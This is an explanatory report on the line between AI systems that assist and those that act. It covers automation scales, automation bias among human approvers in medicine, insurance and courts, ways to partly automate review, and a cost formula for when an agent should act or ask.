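# When an AI system may act instead of advise, and whether high-stakes review can be partly automated

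## What separates an AI system that assists from one that acts?

An AI system assists when it produces information, a draft or a recommendation that has no effect until a person acts on it. It acts when its output takes effect without a person deciding on that case. Hospitals, insurers, benefit offices and software companies use AI in both ways, sometimes with the same model, and each has to decide when a system may move from assisting to acting.

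Much of the difficulty concerns review, which means checking a case, a piece of work or a proposed action and deciding whether it passes. Radiologists review scans for signs of cancer, claims handlers review insurance claims, and engineers review commands before a coding program runs them. Review is often the last check before something happens, so a reviewer's mistake tends to take effect before anyone catches it.

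Suppose a policyholder sends an insurer photographs of a flooded kitchen, a plumber's report and a repair quote for 4,000 euros. At the first stage, the insurer's software only makes suggestions, showing the handler the policy clause that seems to apply and flagging the quote as high for the area. At the second, it drafts the settlement letter, which the handler edits and sends. At the third, it acts after approval, preparing the payment for the handler to release with a button. If the software acts unless vetoed, the payment goes out at five o'clock unless the handler stops it. If it acts and reports, it pays at once and adds the claim to a list that the handler reads the next morning. At the last stage, it pays or declines the claim, and no one at the company hears of it unless the policyholder complains.

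The software's analysis of the kitchen may be identical at all six stages, but the stages differ in what happens if the handler does nothing. If the handler is ill or overworked, the claim stays unpaid at every stage up to and including the approval button, but is paid from the veto stage onwards. The line between assistance and action therefore falls between approval and veto. Human approval, in this strict sense, means that a person must accept a proposed decision before it takes effect.

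For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, the difference between assisting and acting lies outside the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the model produces text, including plans and "tool calls" (lines in a fixed format that name a function to run). Separate software executes those calls and enforces permissions. Whether "pay claim 1182" is advice or a payment depends on whether that software shows it on the handler's screen or sends it to the bank. A company can therefore turn a system that assists into one that acts by changing a permission, without changing or retesting the model.

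According to an undated post on the engineering site of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), the same model can be fine for drafting and unacceptable for acting. The post sets out four rising levels: suggesting, drafting, routing (sending a prepared change to whoever must approve it) and executing. It says execution should be treated differently even when the error rate stays the same, because automation can repeat one wrong decision across 5,000 support tickets, turning a minor error into an incident. Software can also write 5,000 wrong drafts, but somebody has to send them and could notice the pattern.

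### The older scales of automation

Engineers worked on this problem decades before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator could teach one such arm, then under development at MIT, to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut, pulled, and measured the force. It repeated this if the nut still resisted, and returned control once the nut came free. A person set up the job and could stop it, but did not decide on any single turn. The arm did not fit the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not, and Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation instead.

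Their original table was three pages long. The table below paraphrases the condensed version that later writers usually print and applies it to the kitchen claim.

| Level | What the computer does | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The handler reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Lists every option | Pay, pay in part, decline, investigate |
| 3 | Narrows the list | Pay or pay in part |
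| 4 | Suggests one option | "Pay 3,600 euros" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The handler releases the payment |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | The payment leaves at five o'clock |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The claim appears on the morning list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The handler can look the claim up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | The software lists only payments that it scores as unusual |
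| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No report and no way to step in |

An AI system begins to act at level 6. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what people learn afterwards, which matters because nobody can call back a payment they have not heard of. A weakness of level 9 is that a bad payment stays off the list if the software scores it as ordinary.

Critics complained that the scale doesn't help designers choose a level, but its inventors never meant it to. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. A bigger problem for this report is that the scale gives a whole system a single number. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) fixes this by dividing the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing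 it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

The insurer's software might fetch the policy, the weather records and the customer's earlier claims without being asked, which is nearly full automation of the first function. It might also compute a fraud score on every claim with no one involved. For the decision, it might stop at level 4 and suggest a single outcome, then wait for someone to press the button before carrying it out. This system is automated at the start but not at the end. Another insurer could have the opposite arrangement, in which handlers read and decide everything themselves and software then makes the payment, writes the letter and closes the file.

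The model also came with a way to judge such choices. Designers should first consider how a level of automation affects the mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills of the people who remain. They should then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. This order follows from Parasuraman and colleagues' opening claim that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, a handler who used to read every file and now approves suggestions has a different job, and may do it worse.

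### Scales for AI agents

Companies now use the word "agents" to market AI systems that act, but Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the term still has no standard definition. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on a language model directing its own processes and use of tools. Neither definition specifies which steps need a person's consent. Lassiter and Bent also cite a user study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to type an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

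*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to run without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent does its tasks, and from agency, which is its capacity to carry out intended actions and depends on its tools. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unwatched has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask the user has high agency and low autonomy. Developers can therefore choose to give even a very capable agent little autonomy.

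One comparison shows this by keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same and changing only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- As an **operator**, the user plans and does the research, and the agent offers search terms, summaries or code completions, executing nothing without invocation or approval.
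- As a **collaborator**, the user edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it, and can take over any of its work at any moment.
- As a **consultant**, the user comments and asks for changes while the agent plans and does most of the work. The user can pause the agent but may have no way to take the controls.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or reaches an action that calls for a sign-off.
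- As an **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, and has no other means of intervening.

In the fourth role, "approver", the user approves only the few steps that somebody marked in advance or that the agent itself classes as consequential. The agent chooses the databases, datasets and methods on its own. In the terms used above, such an agent acts on most steps and waits for human approval on some. Feng and colleagues list as open problems how an agent can reliably identify consequential actions and how to keep users from approving them without scrutiny. They also observe that if an approver-level agent can earn revenue after one simple click, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no click.

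They propose that an outside body use the scale to certify the highest level at which an agent may run with a given set of tools in a given setting. A new tool or setting would void the certificate. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent with no help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent passes a set score. This test is slightly at odds with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate, because an agent may need help either because its developers made it wait for consent or because it is not good enough to finish. The evaluator could tell which only from the log of what the user did.

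The framework also has a gap when applied to review. It defines the user as whoever makes the request, which in the kitchen claim is the insurer. The policyholder, who bears the result, has none of the five roles.

### Rashid's boundary between recommending and acting

*From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026), an article in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, gives more weight to the person who bears the result. It examines what happens when a retrieval-augmented generation system, in which a language model looks up documents and composes an answer from them, gains the power to call tools. The system can then retrieve, reason and execute in one sequence. Rashid claims that the step from informing to executing crosses a normative boundary, meaning that it changes what people owe one another as well as what the software can do.

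A companion essay, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, argues that advisory systems influenced people but still left a person to take the action. The pause before acting mattered morally because someone could ask whether to act at all, or notice that a possible action was wrong, unlawful or premature. Without that pause, no one has clearly authorised the particular act. When an agent deletes the wrong record, blame may fall on the user, the developer, the organisation, the model's provider, the person who connected the tool or the person who failed to read the log.

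Rashid offers four criteria for deciding whether a system has crossed the boundary from assisting to acting: causal efficacy (whether it can change something outside itself), autonomy (whether it chooses the means or follows a precise instruction), irreversibility (how hard the consequences are to undo) and moral salience (whether the action matters for people, their rights, resources or trust). A system that meets them holds what Rashid calls "delegated executable authority". Rashid proposes three remedies rather than asking developers to stop building such systems. Traceability lets people reconstruct how an action came about, reversibility lets them interrupt or correct it, and containment limits what the system may do, even on request. These remedies are meant to keep AI within human practices of authorisation, accountability and repair.

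The argument is persuasive about what a pause is for, but the criteria seem to combine two separate questions. An output is an act if it takes effect without a person's decision. How hard it is to undo and how much it matters bear on whether anyone should allow it. An insurer whose software suspends a payment has still acted even if the payment is restored a month later, and it should not be able to say that the system only advised because the suspension was temporary. An output can also be an act without any autonomy. A fixed rule that rejects every claim filed after ninety days does not choose how to reach a goal, but the policyholder is no better off than if it did.

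Another objection is that the boundary focuses too much on the machine. *Behind the Paper*, an essay on another article about the passage from assistants to agents, starts from the idea that action is distributed across people, AI systems and institutional structures of delegation and supervision. On this view, the insurer settles the claim through both software and staff, and the useful question is how it divided the work between them. The two views are largely compatible, because an institution that is responsible for everything its software does still has to know which steps no person checked.

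### Where the line blurs

A system that formally only assists can still decide some cases in practice. Suppose a fraud team receives 1,000 claims a week and has the staff to open 50. Software ranks the claims by suspicion, and the investigators start at the top. A person decides each of those 50, but the ranking determines which 950 are never opened. If the software ranks a fraudulent claim 600th, no investigator will see it. Under the four-function model, this system still counts as automating only analysis, not decisions.

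Defaults have a similar effect. If the handler's screen opens with "decline" selected and a reason filled in, the handler can change it, but doing so takes some typing and perhaps an explanation to a supervisor. People rarely change defaults, so whoever sets the default decides most of the cases.

When a handler approves every recommendation within seconds, nobody is really checking it, and in practice the approval only delays the payment. The IET post warns that when everything needs approval, approvals become routine, and that routine approvals are a risk of their own. The handler's rate of agreement with the software does not reveal the problem, since 99 percent agreement may mean that the software is excellent or that the handler is not checking. The catch rate is more informative. It is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a reviewer, human or machine, stops. One way to measure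 it is to slip known errors into the queue and count how many are stopped. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, lowers the catch rate. Where the rate is close to zero, the system is acting, even if the procedure manual says it only advises. Courts face the same difficulty when they have to determine who really made a decision.

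### Three ways to automate part of a review

Partial automation of review means that the system decides some cases or steps alone and people decide the rest. It comes in three forms, which fail in different ways.

In automation by case, the system decides the clear cases alone. The insurer might let software pay every claim under 500 euros with an estimated fraud risk below 2 percent, and send the others to handlers. These limits form the threshold, the stated condition, such as a risk score or error rate, above or below which the system may act alone. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides alone, so if 60 percent of claims meet the threshold, coverage is 60 percent. Such a rule depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If one in ten of the claims scored just under 2 percent turns out to be fraudulent, the insurer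 is paying about five times as many fraudulent claims in that group as it planned for, without a handler checking them.

Automation by step gives the machine part of the work on every case, such as extracting dates and amounts from the file or doing a first reading, and leaves the verdict to a person. The closest parallel is *Impacts of machine learning on work*, which applies the same four functions to information-processing tasks to examine how machine learning might change or automate them. The danger is that the software omits something the person needs. If its summary leaves out the plumber's remark about an old leak, even a careful handler will decide without that information. Coverage is zero here, although the machine processes every claim.

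Where two people check each case independently, as with mammograms in some screening programmes or large payments in many companies, automation by reviewer replaces one of them with a machine. Its value depends on whether the machine and the remaining person make different mistakes. If each misses 20 percent of bad claims and the misses are independent, 4 percent get past both. If both miss the same claims, the second check catches nothing extra and 20 percent get through.

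An organisation can try any of these before it lets the system decide. In a trial period called shadow running, it records the system's decisions without acting on them and compares them with people's. Before the trial, it must also set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that would still count as no worse. If handlers wrongly pay 3 percent of claims and the margin is one percentage point, the trial has to show that the system's error rate is below 4 percent, even after allowing for chance.

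A low error rate does not settle the matter, however, and six considerations recur wherever people argue about letting a system act:

- **Severity** is the harm that one wrong decision does, which is small for an overpaid kitchen and large for a missed tumour.
- **Reversibility** is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action after noticing the error.
- **Error rate** is the share of decisions that are wrong, and it means most beside the rate of the people who now decide the same cases.
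- **Detectability** is the chance that someone notices an error in time; a policyholder whose claim the insurer wrongly declines will probably complain, and one whom it overpays probably will not.
- **Contestability** is the ability of the person affected to challenge the decision before someone with the power to change it.
- **Accountability** requires an identifiable person or organisation that must explain the decision and make good the harm.

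## Does a person who approves each case catch the system's mistakes?

Hospitals, courts and benefit offices often bring in AI on the condition that a person approves each decision. This is reassuring because it seems to combine the system's speed with human judgment. Whether it protects anyone depends largely on how often that person catches the system's mistakes, and experiments in several professions now give some idea of how often that happens.

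### The case for an approver

An approver can know things that never reached the system. The insurer's handler may remember that the same plumber inflated three earlier quotes, or that a river flooded the street last week. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a systematic review, describes a system for diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans. Radiologists confirm, change or reject the software's assessment, using information about the patient that the algorithm does not have.

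Local knowledge matters more when developers built the system for somewhere else. Participants interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* said that health models in poorer countries often rely on data from richer ones, so local experts have to check the predictions. One participant said the utility of a model with accuracy scores of 99 percent was "just not that much".

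In psychiatry, the missing context may be the patient's own account. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* that testimony is often a psychiatrist's main source of knowledge. If a patient reports worsening suicidal thoughts but a risk tool rates the danger as low, a clinician who has listened to the patient is well placed to see that the tool is wrong. But Madeira and colleagues warn that the clinician may instead trust the score over the patient's account.

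Approval also gives the decision an owner whom the patient can question and a regulator can hold responsible, and it happens before the decision can cause harm. Green (2021) criticizes human approval in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* but gives a good reason to prefer it to a right of appeal. An appeal puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and a remedy can take a long time.

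Except for the point about ownership, all of this assumes that the approver notices when a proposal is wrong and approves it when it is right. Suppose the insurer's software proposes 1,000 payments and 20 are wrong. A handler with a catch rate of 50 percent stops ten of them. If she also refuses 15 of the 980 correct payments, the insurer ends up with 25 wrong outcomes instead of 20. Approval reduces errors only if the approver rejects more wrong proposals than correct ones, so her catch rate alone is not enough to tell whether approval helps.

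### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct recent test, a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference works. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

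Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of the first group's cases and 76.1 percent of the second group's.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those three accounted for the whole loss, it was about 28 points on each. Also, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

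However, the trial was small and used invented patients. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that did include this comparison. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect support made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided. So when the AI is wrong, a reviewer who sees its answer may be a worse check than one who doesn't.

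An older experiment found a much larger effect. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

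| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group followed enough bad suggestions to misread more than half of those mammograms. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice because the system was a simulation.

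Evidence from ordinary care is less bleak. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, which implies that they caught about three quarters of the errors, though 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drugs. So the catch rate depends on the task, the reviewer and how hard the error is to see.

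### Why approvers miss errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, as when a handler passes a forged invoice that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation. Skitka and colleagues, who studied both, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have. Further checking looks like wasted effort when an answer is already available.

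*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also tend to defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. Adding an explanation does not reliably help, and the same review reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Anchoring happens earlier, when the approver first reads the case. A handler who sees "pay 3,600 euros" before opening the file starts from that figure and looks for reasons to move away from it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) studied this using signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell good cases from bad ones separately from how much evidence they want before saying yes. Participants who saw no recommendation stayed cautious, while those who saw one said yes on less evidence, and their standard kept shifting as they watched the system work. Overall performance was the same in both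 groups, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change.

An anchor's effect on a decision depends on what went into the anchor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

A machine that is nearly always right is also hard to monitor. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial control rooms. A company automates a process because the machine outperforms the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is performing well. Bainbridge drew on wartime and postwar research on vigilance, which had found that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about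 half an hour when very little happens on it. The machine also takes over the easy parts of the job, so the operator's remaining work is harder than before, and it requires skills that fade without practice.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are rested and paying attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find a target learn to stop looking sooner, which is nearly always the right decision because so few images contain one.

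Approval can therefore catch fewer mistakes per hour as the software improves. Suppose better software cuts the share of wrong payments from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the handler's catch rate falls from 90 to 60 percent because errors have become rare. Customers are better off, since the share of payments still wrong after review falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. But the handler used to stop nine bad payments in every hundred and now stops about one in every 170, for the same hours of work. The trials above may also overstate how many mistakes approvers would catch in practice. Half of the AI's answers were wrong in one arm of the Pakistani trial, as were almost a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study, and reviewers in a working hospital would see errors far less often.

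Rejecting an AI system's recommendation also tends to mean more work and risk for the approver than accepting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to needless treatment. To override it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and could be liable if the tool turns out to be right. This gives a busy doctor a strong reason to order the biopsy.

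In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet* of 6 June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that such pressures make human oversight of medical AI more symbolic than real. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that requiring someone always to be available is an unrealistic safeguard and may even increase the risk.

### Approvers who overrule a machine that is right

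People also reject good advice, so telling them to be more sceptical would not solve the whole problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 points above the unaided physicians. The physicians' final answers therefore left out most of what the model could have contributed.

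*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) similarly found that AI advice moved people's beliefs in the right direction, but that they still gave weight to their first impression even though the AI was often more accurate than they were. This pattern appeared both in its own experiment and in earlier data from radiologists.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such findings contradict what medical informatics calls its fundamental theorem,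 that a person with a computer will do better than either alone. But it also says that tests of diagnostic reasoning leave out much of what clinicians do.

These results are consistent with automation bias if we distinguish a handler's willingness to refuse proposals from the ability to tell which ones should be refused. A warning to be careful increases that willingness, so the handler stops more bad payments but also more good ones, and the insurer may gain nothing.

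Judges often reject a system's recommendations. Many American judges see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and they are free to ignore it. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, about 70 percent of the time. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release, which raises detention rates, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges at first changed their decisions in response to a tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practices.

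The record is mixed, though. *Man and machine* also reports that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, although observational studies cannot establish that the tools were the cause. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of its errors. In London, by contrast, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

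### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green's survey covers 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that good evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything. Discretion often makes results worse. "Meaningful" has no agreed definition, and the conditions usually included in it (the power to override the system, an understanding of it, and independence from it) either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

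Green also claims that oversight rules do harm, because they make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court acknowledged that COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, was imperfect, but allowed its use in sentencing as long as judges exercised discretion over the score. The court relied on that discretion instead of deciding whether the tool was good enough. The vendor and the agency can also blame the official who approved a decision when it goes wrong.

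Before an agency adopted an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, he would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task, and to show evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy would fail the review, regardless of who was supposed to supervise it.

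Several writers on medicine have reached similar views. Nicholson Price, a law professor at Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that regulators can do some of the work of governing medical AI and hospitals must do some, but that much of it still falls to the individual clinician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports his conclusion that current oversight relies too heavily on clinicians. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.

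Others would try to improve human approval before abandoning it. Madeira and colleagues propose a "human-in-reasoning" standard, under which a clinician has to understand an output's limits, test it against the patient, and record reasons for following or departing from it. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight requires "epistemic independence", the ability to form a judgment that does not derive from the machine's. On this view, the experiments show that careless approval fails but provide little evidence about careful approval. This argument has some merit, because most of the studies gave people an answer and little reason to doubt it. But both papers leave it to future research to test whether their proposals work. Green could accept the proposals if they passed such tests, since his scheme lets an agency keep human approval if it has evidence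 that the approval is effective. The remaining dispute is mostly about who has to produce the evidence, and when.

A more serious difficulty for Green is that delaying a better system prolongs the mistakes officials make every day without one, which nobody had to justify in writing. He accepts that algorithms can be more accurate and consistent than public servants. His requirement also applies before adoption, but the share of errors that reviewers catch can fall afterwards, as they get used to the system or its errors become rarer. An agency that met the requirement would still need to check later whether its reviewers were catching mistakes.

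### Conditions under which review works

The most obvious remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the machine's. The handler writes down what she would pay before the screen shows the software's figure, and if the two differ, someone reviews the case again. This keeps the errors of person and machine more independent, but it saves no time, because the handler has to read every file in full. The evidence is also indirect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that people kept a steadier standard without recommendations, but it did not test what happens when the recommendation comes second.

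Reviewers can give each case that much attention only if they see few cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants supervised an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by regrading every test by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's, which left the AI with no useful role. The groups later came up with ways to concentrate on a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students to whom the AI had given too few points to pass. The last of these criteria selects cases by how much harm an error would do. The others rely on guesses about where the AI goes wrong, so they would miss a mistake in an ordinary-looking test.

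A machine can also help direct a reviewer's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested two cues together in a trial designed much like the Pakistani one. The 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One cue stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a traffic light for each case, with an accuracy rating that the researchers had averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

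The trial can't show which cue helped. If it was the traffic light, the improvement came partly from the three other models, which in effect did a first review that showed the physicians where to look. A green light on a case that all the models had misjudged could make physicians less likely to catch the mistake.

Reviewers also need the time and authority to reject the system's outputs. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, list knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly asks organisations in its *Human review* guidance to give reviewers a manageable caseload, training and independence, and to log overrides and the reasons for them. Logging only overrides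 adds to the paperwork of rejecting an output, which is the burden that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe. In Madeira and colleagues' version, clinicians give reasons for following a high-stakes output as well as for rejecting it, so both choices take the same amount of work.

An organisation still needs to plant errors to find out whether its reviewers are catching them. The ICO suggests a version of this called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information. Planting errors also makes bad cases more common, which should counter the habit of stopping the search too soon, and reviewers who learn what they missed can improve. The organisation has to make the planted errors resemble real ones and remove any that reviewers miss before they take effect.

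The insurer also needs to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If a handler stops 15 of 20 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 75 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. If she stops 150 of 200, the range narrows to about 68 to 81 percent. If she reviews 200 claims a day and four of them contain planted errors, it takes ten working weeks to test her on 200 errors.

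Suppose the handlers catch 20 percent of the software's errors. The insurer could give them fewer claims and more time for each, or it could stop asking for their approval because most errors get past them anyway. If the payments are small and recoverable and the software rarely gets them wrong, the handlers' hours may do more good on other claims. For tumours, a catch rate of 20 percent would be alarming, but removing the radiologist would let those errors through too, unless the software or another check made up for the loss. To choose, the organisation also has to know how often the machine errs alone, how many of its correct proposals the reviewers reject, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how many more errors a better review would catch for the money.

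## How can one calculate when a system should act and when it should ask?

A short calculation can show whether approval is worth its cost. Suppose a coding agent can either run a command that would change a company's customer database or ask an engineer first. Let *p* be the probability that the command is right, *L* the loss if a wrong command runs, *c* the cost of asking (mostly the engineer's time) and *h* the engineer's catch rate.

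If the agent acts alone, the expected cost, meaning the average over many such commands, is the chance of an error times the loss:

(1 − *p*)*L*

If it asks, the company pays for the engineer's time on every command and still suffers the errors that she misses:

*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L*

Asking prevents an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*hL* and costs *c*. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*hL* is less than *c*, which rearranges to:

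*p* > 1 − *c*/(*hL*)

Suppose a wrong command costs 10,000 euros and a question costs 5. If the engineer catches 90 percent of wrong commands, *c*/(*hL*) is 5/9,000, so the agent may act alone if it errs less than once in 1,800 commands. If she catches only 15 percent, the fraction is 5/1,500, and the threshold rises to once in 300.

Under this formula, a worse reviewer gives the machine more freedom. Suppose the agent errs once in 400 commands, so that acting alone costs 25 euros per command on average. Asking the careful engineer costs 7.50 euros, and asking the careless one costs 26.25. The careless engineer's review isn't worth the 5 euros it costs, but acting alone still costs more than three times as much as good review. The company's best choice here is to improve the review, an option the formula leaves out because it compares only acting and asking.

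So far the engineer has never refused a good command. Let *f* be the share of right commands that she refuses, and *G* the cost of each such refusal, for example a delayed repair. This adds *pfG* to the cost of asking, and the agent may now act alone if its error rate, 1 − *p*, is below:

(*c* + *fG*)/(*hL* + *fG*)

If the careful engineer refuses 2 percent of good commands and each refusal costs 500 euros, needless refusals add an average of 10 euros per good command, twice the cost of her time. The error rate above which the system should ask then rises from one in 1,800 to about one in 600.

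### Reversibility and the threshold

The loss *L* combines damage that the company can repair with damage that it can't. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 euros is damage that staff can reverse by restoring a backup for 200 euros, provided someone notices in time. The other 1,000 is permanent, perhaps because customers have already acted on wrong balances. If staff notice 80 percent of errors in time, a wrong command costs on average 1,000 + (0.2 × 9,000) + (0.8 × 200) = 2,960 euros. With the careful engineer, and ignoring needless refusals, the agent may act alone if it errs less than about once in 530 commands. If 9,000 euros of the damage is permanent and only 1,000 reversible, it may act alone if it errs less than about once in 1,700.

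The backup helps only if people notice the errors. If nobody does, *L* is 10,000 again. A company can therefore let a system do more alone by making its actions easier to undo or its errors easier to spot, without improving the model. The company can also split an action in two. For example, an agent might move old files to a holding folder without asking, but ask before it empties the folder.

### Chow's reject rule and Horvitz's middle option

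Engineers needed such a rule for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting a character and how the error rate varies with the rejection rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates Chow's rule in modern form. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. This is the formula above with *L* = 1 and a reviewer who never errs. If *c* is 0.2, the machine should answer whether the probability is 88 or 96 percent, because the rule depends only on whether it is above 80 percent.

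Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that real systems usually lack it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For example, an insurer could set one threshold for paying a claim and a stricter one for declining it.

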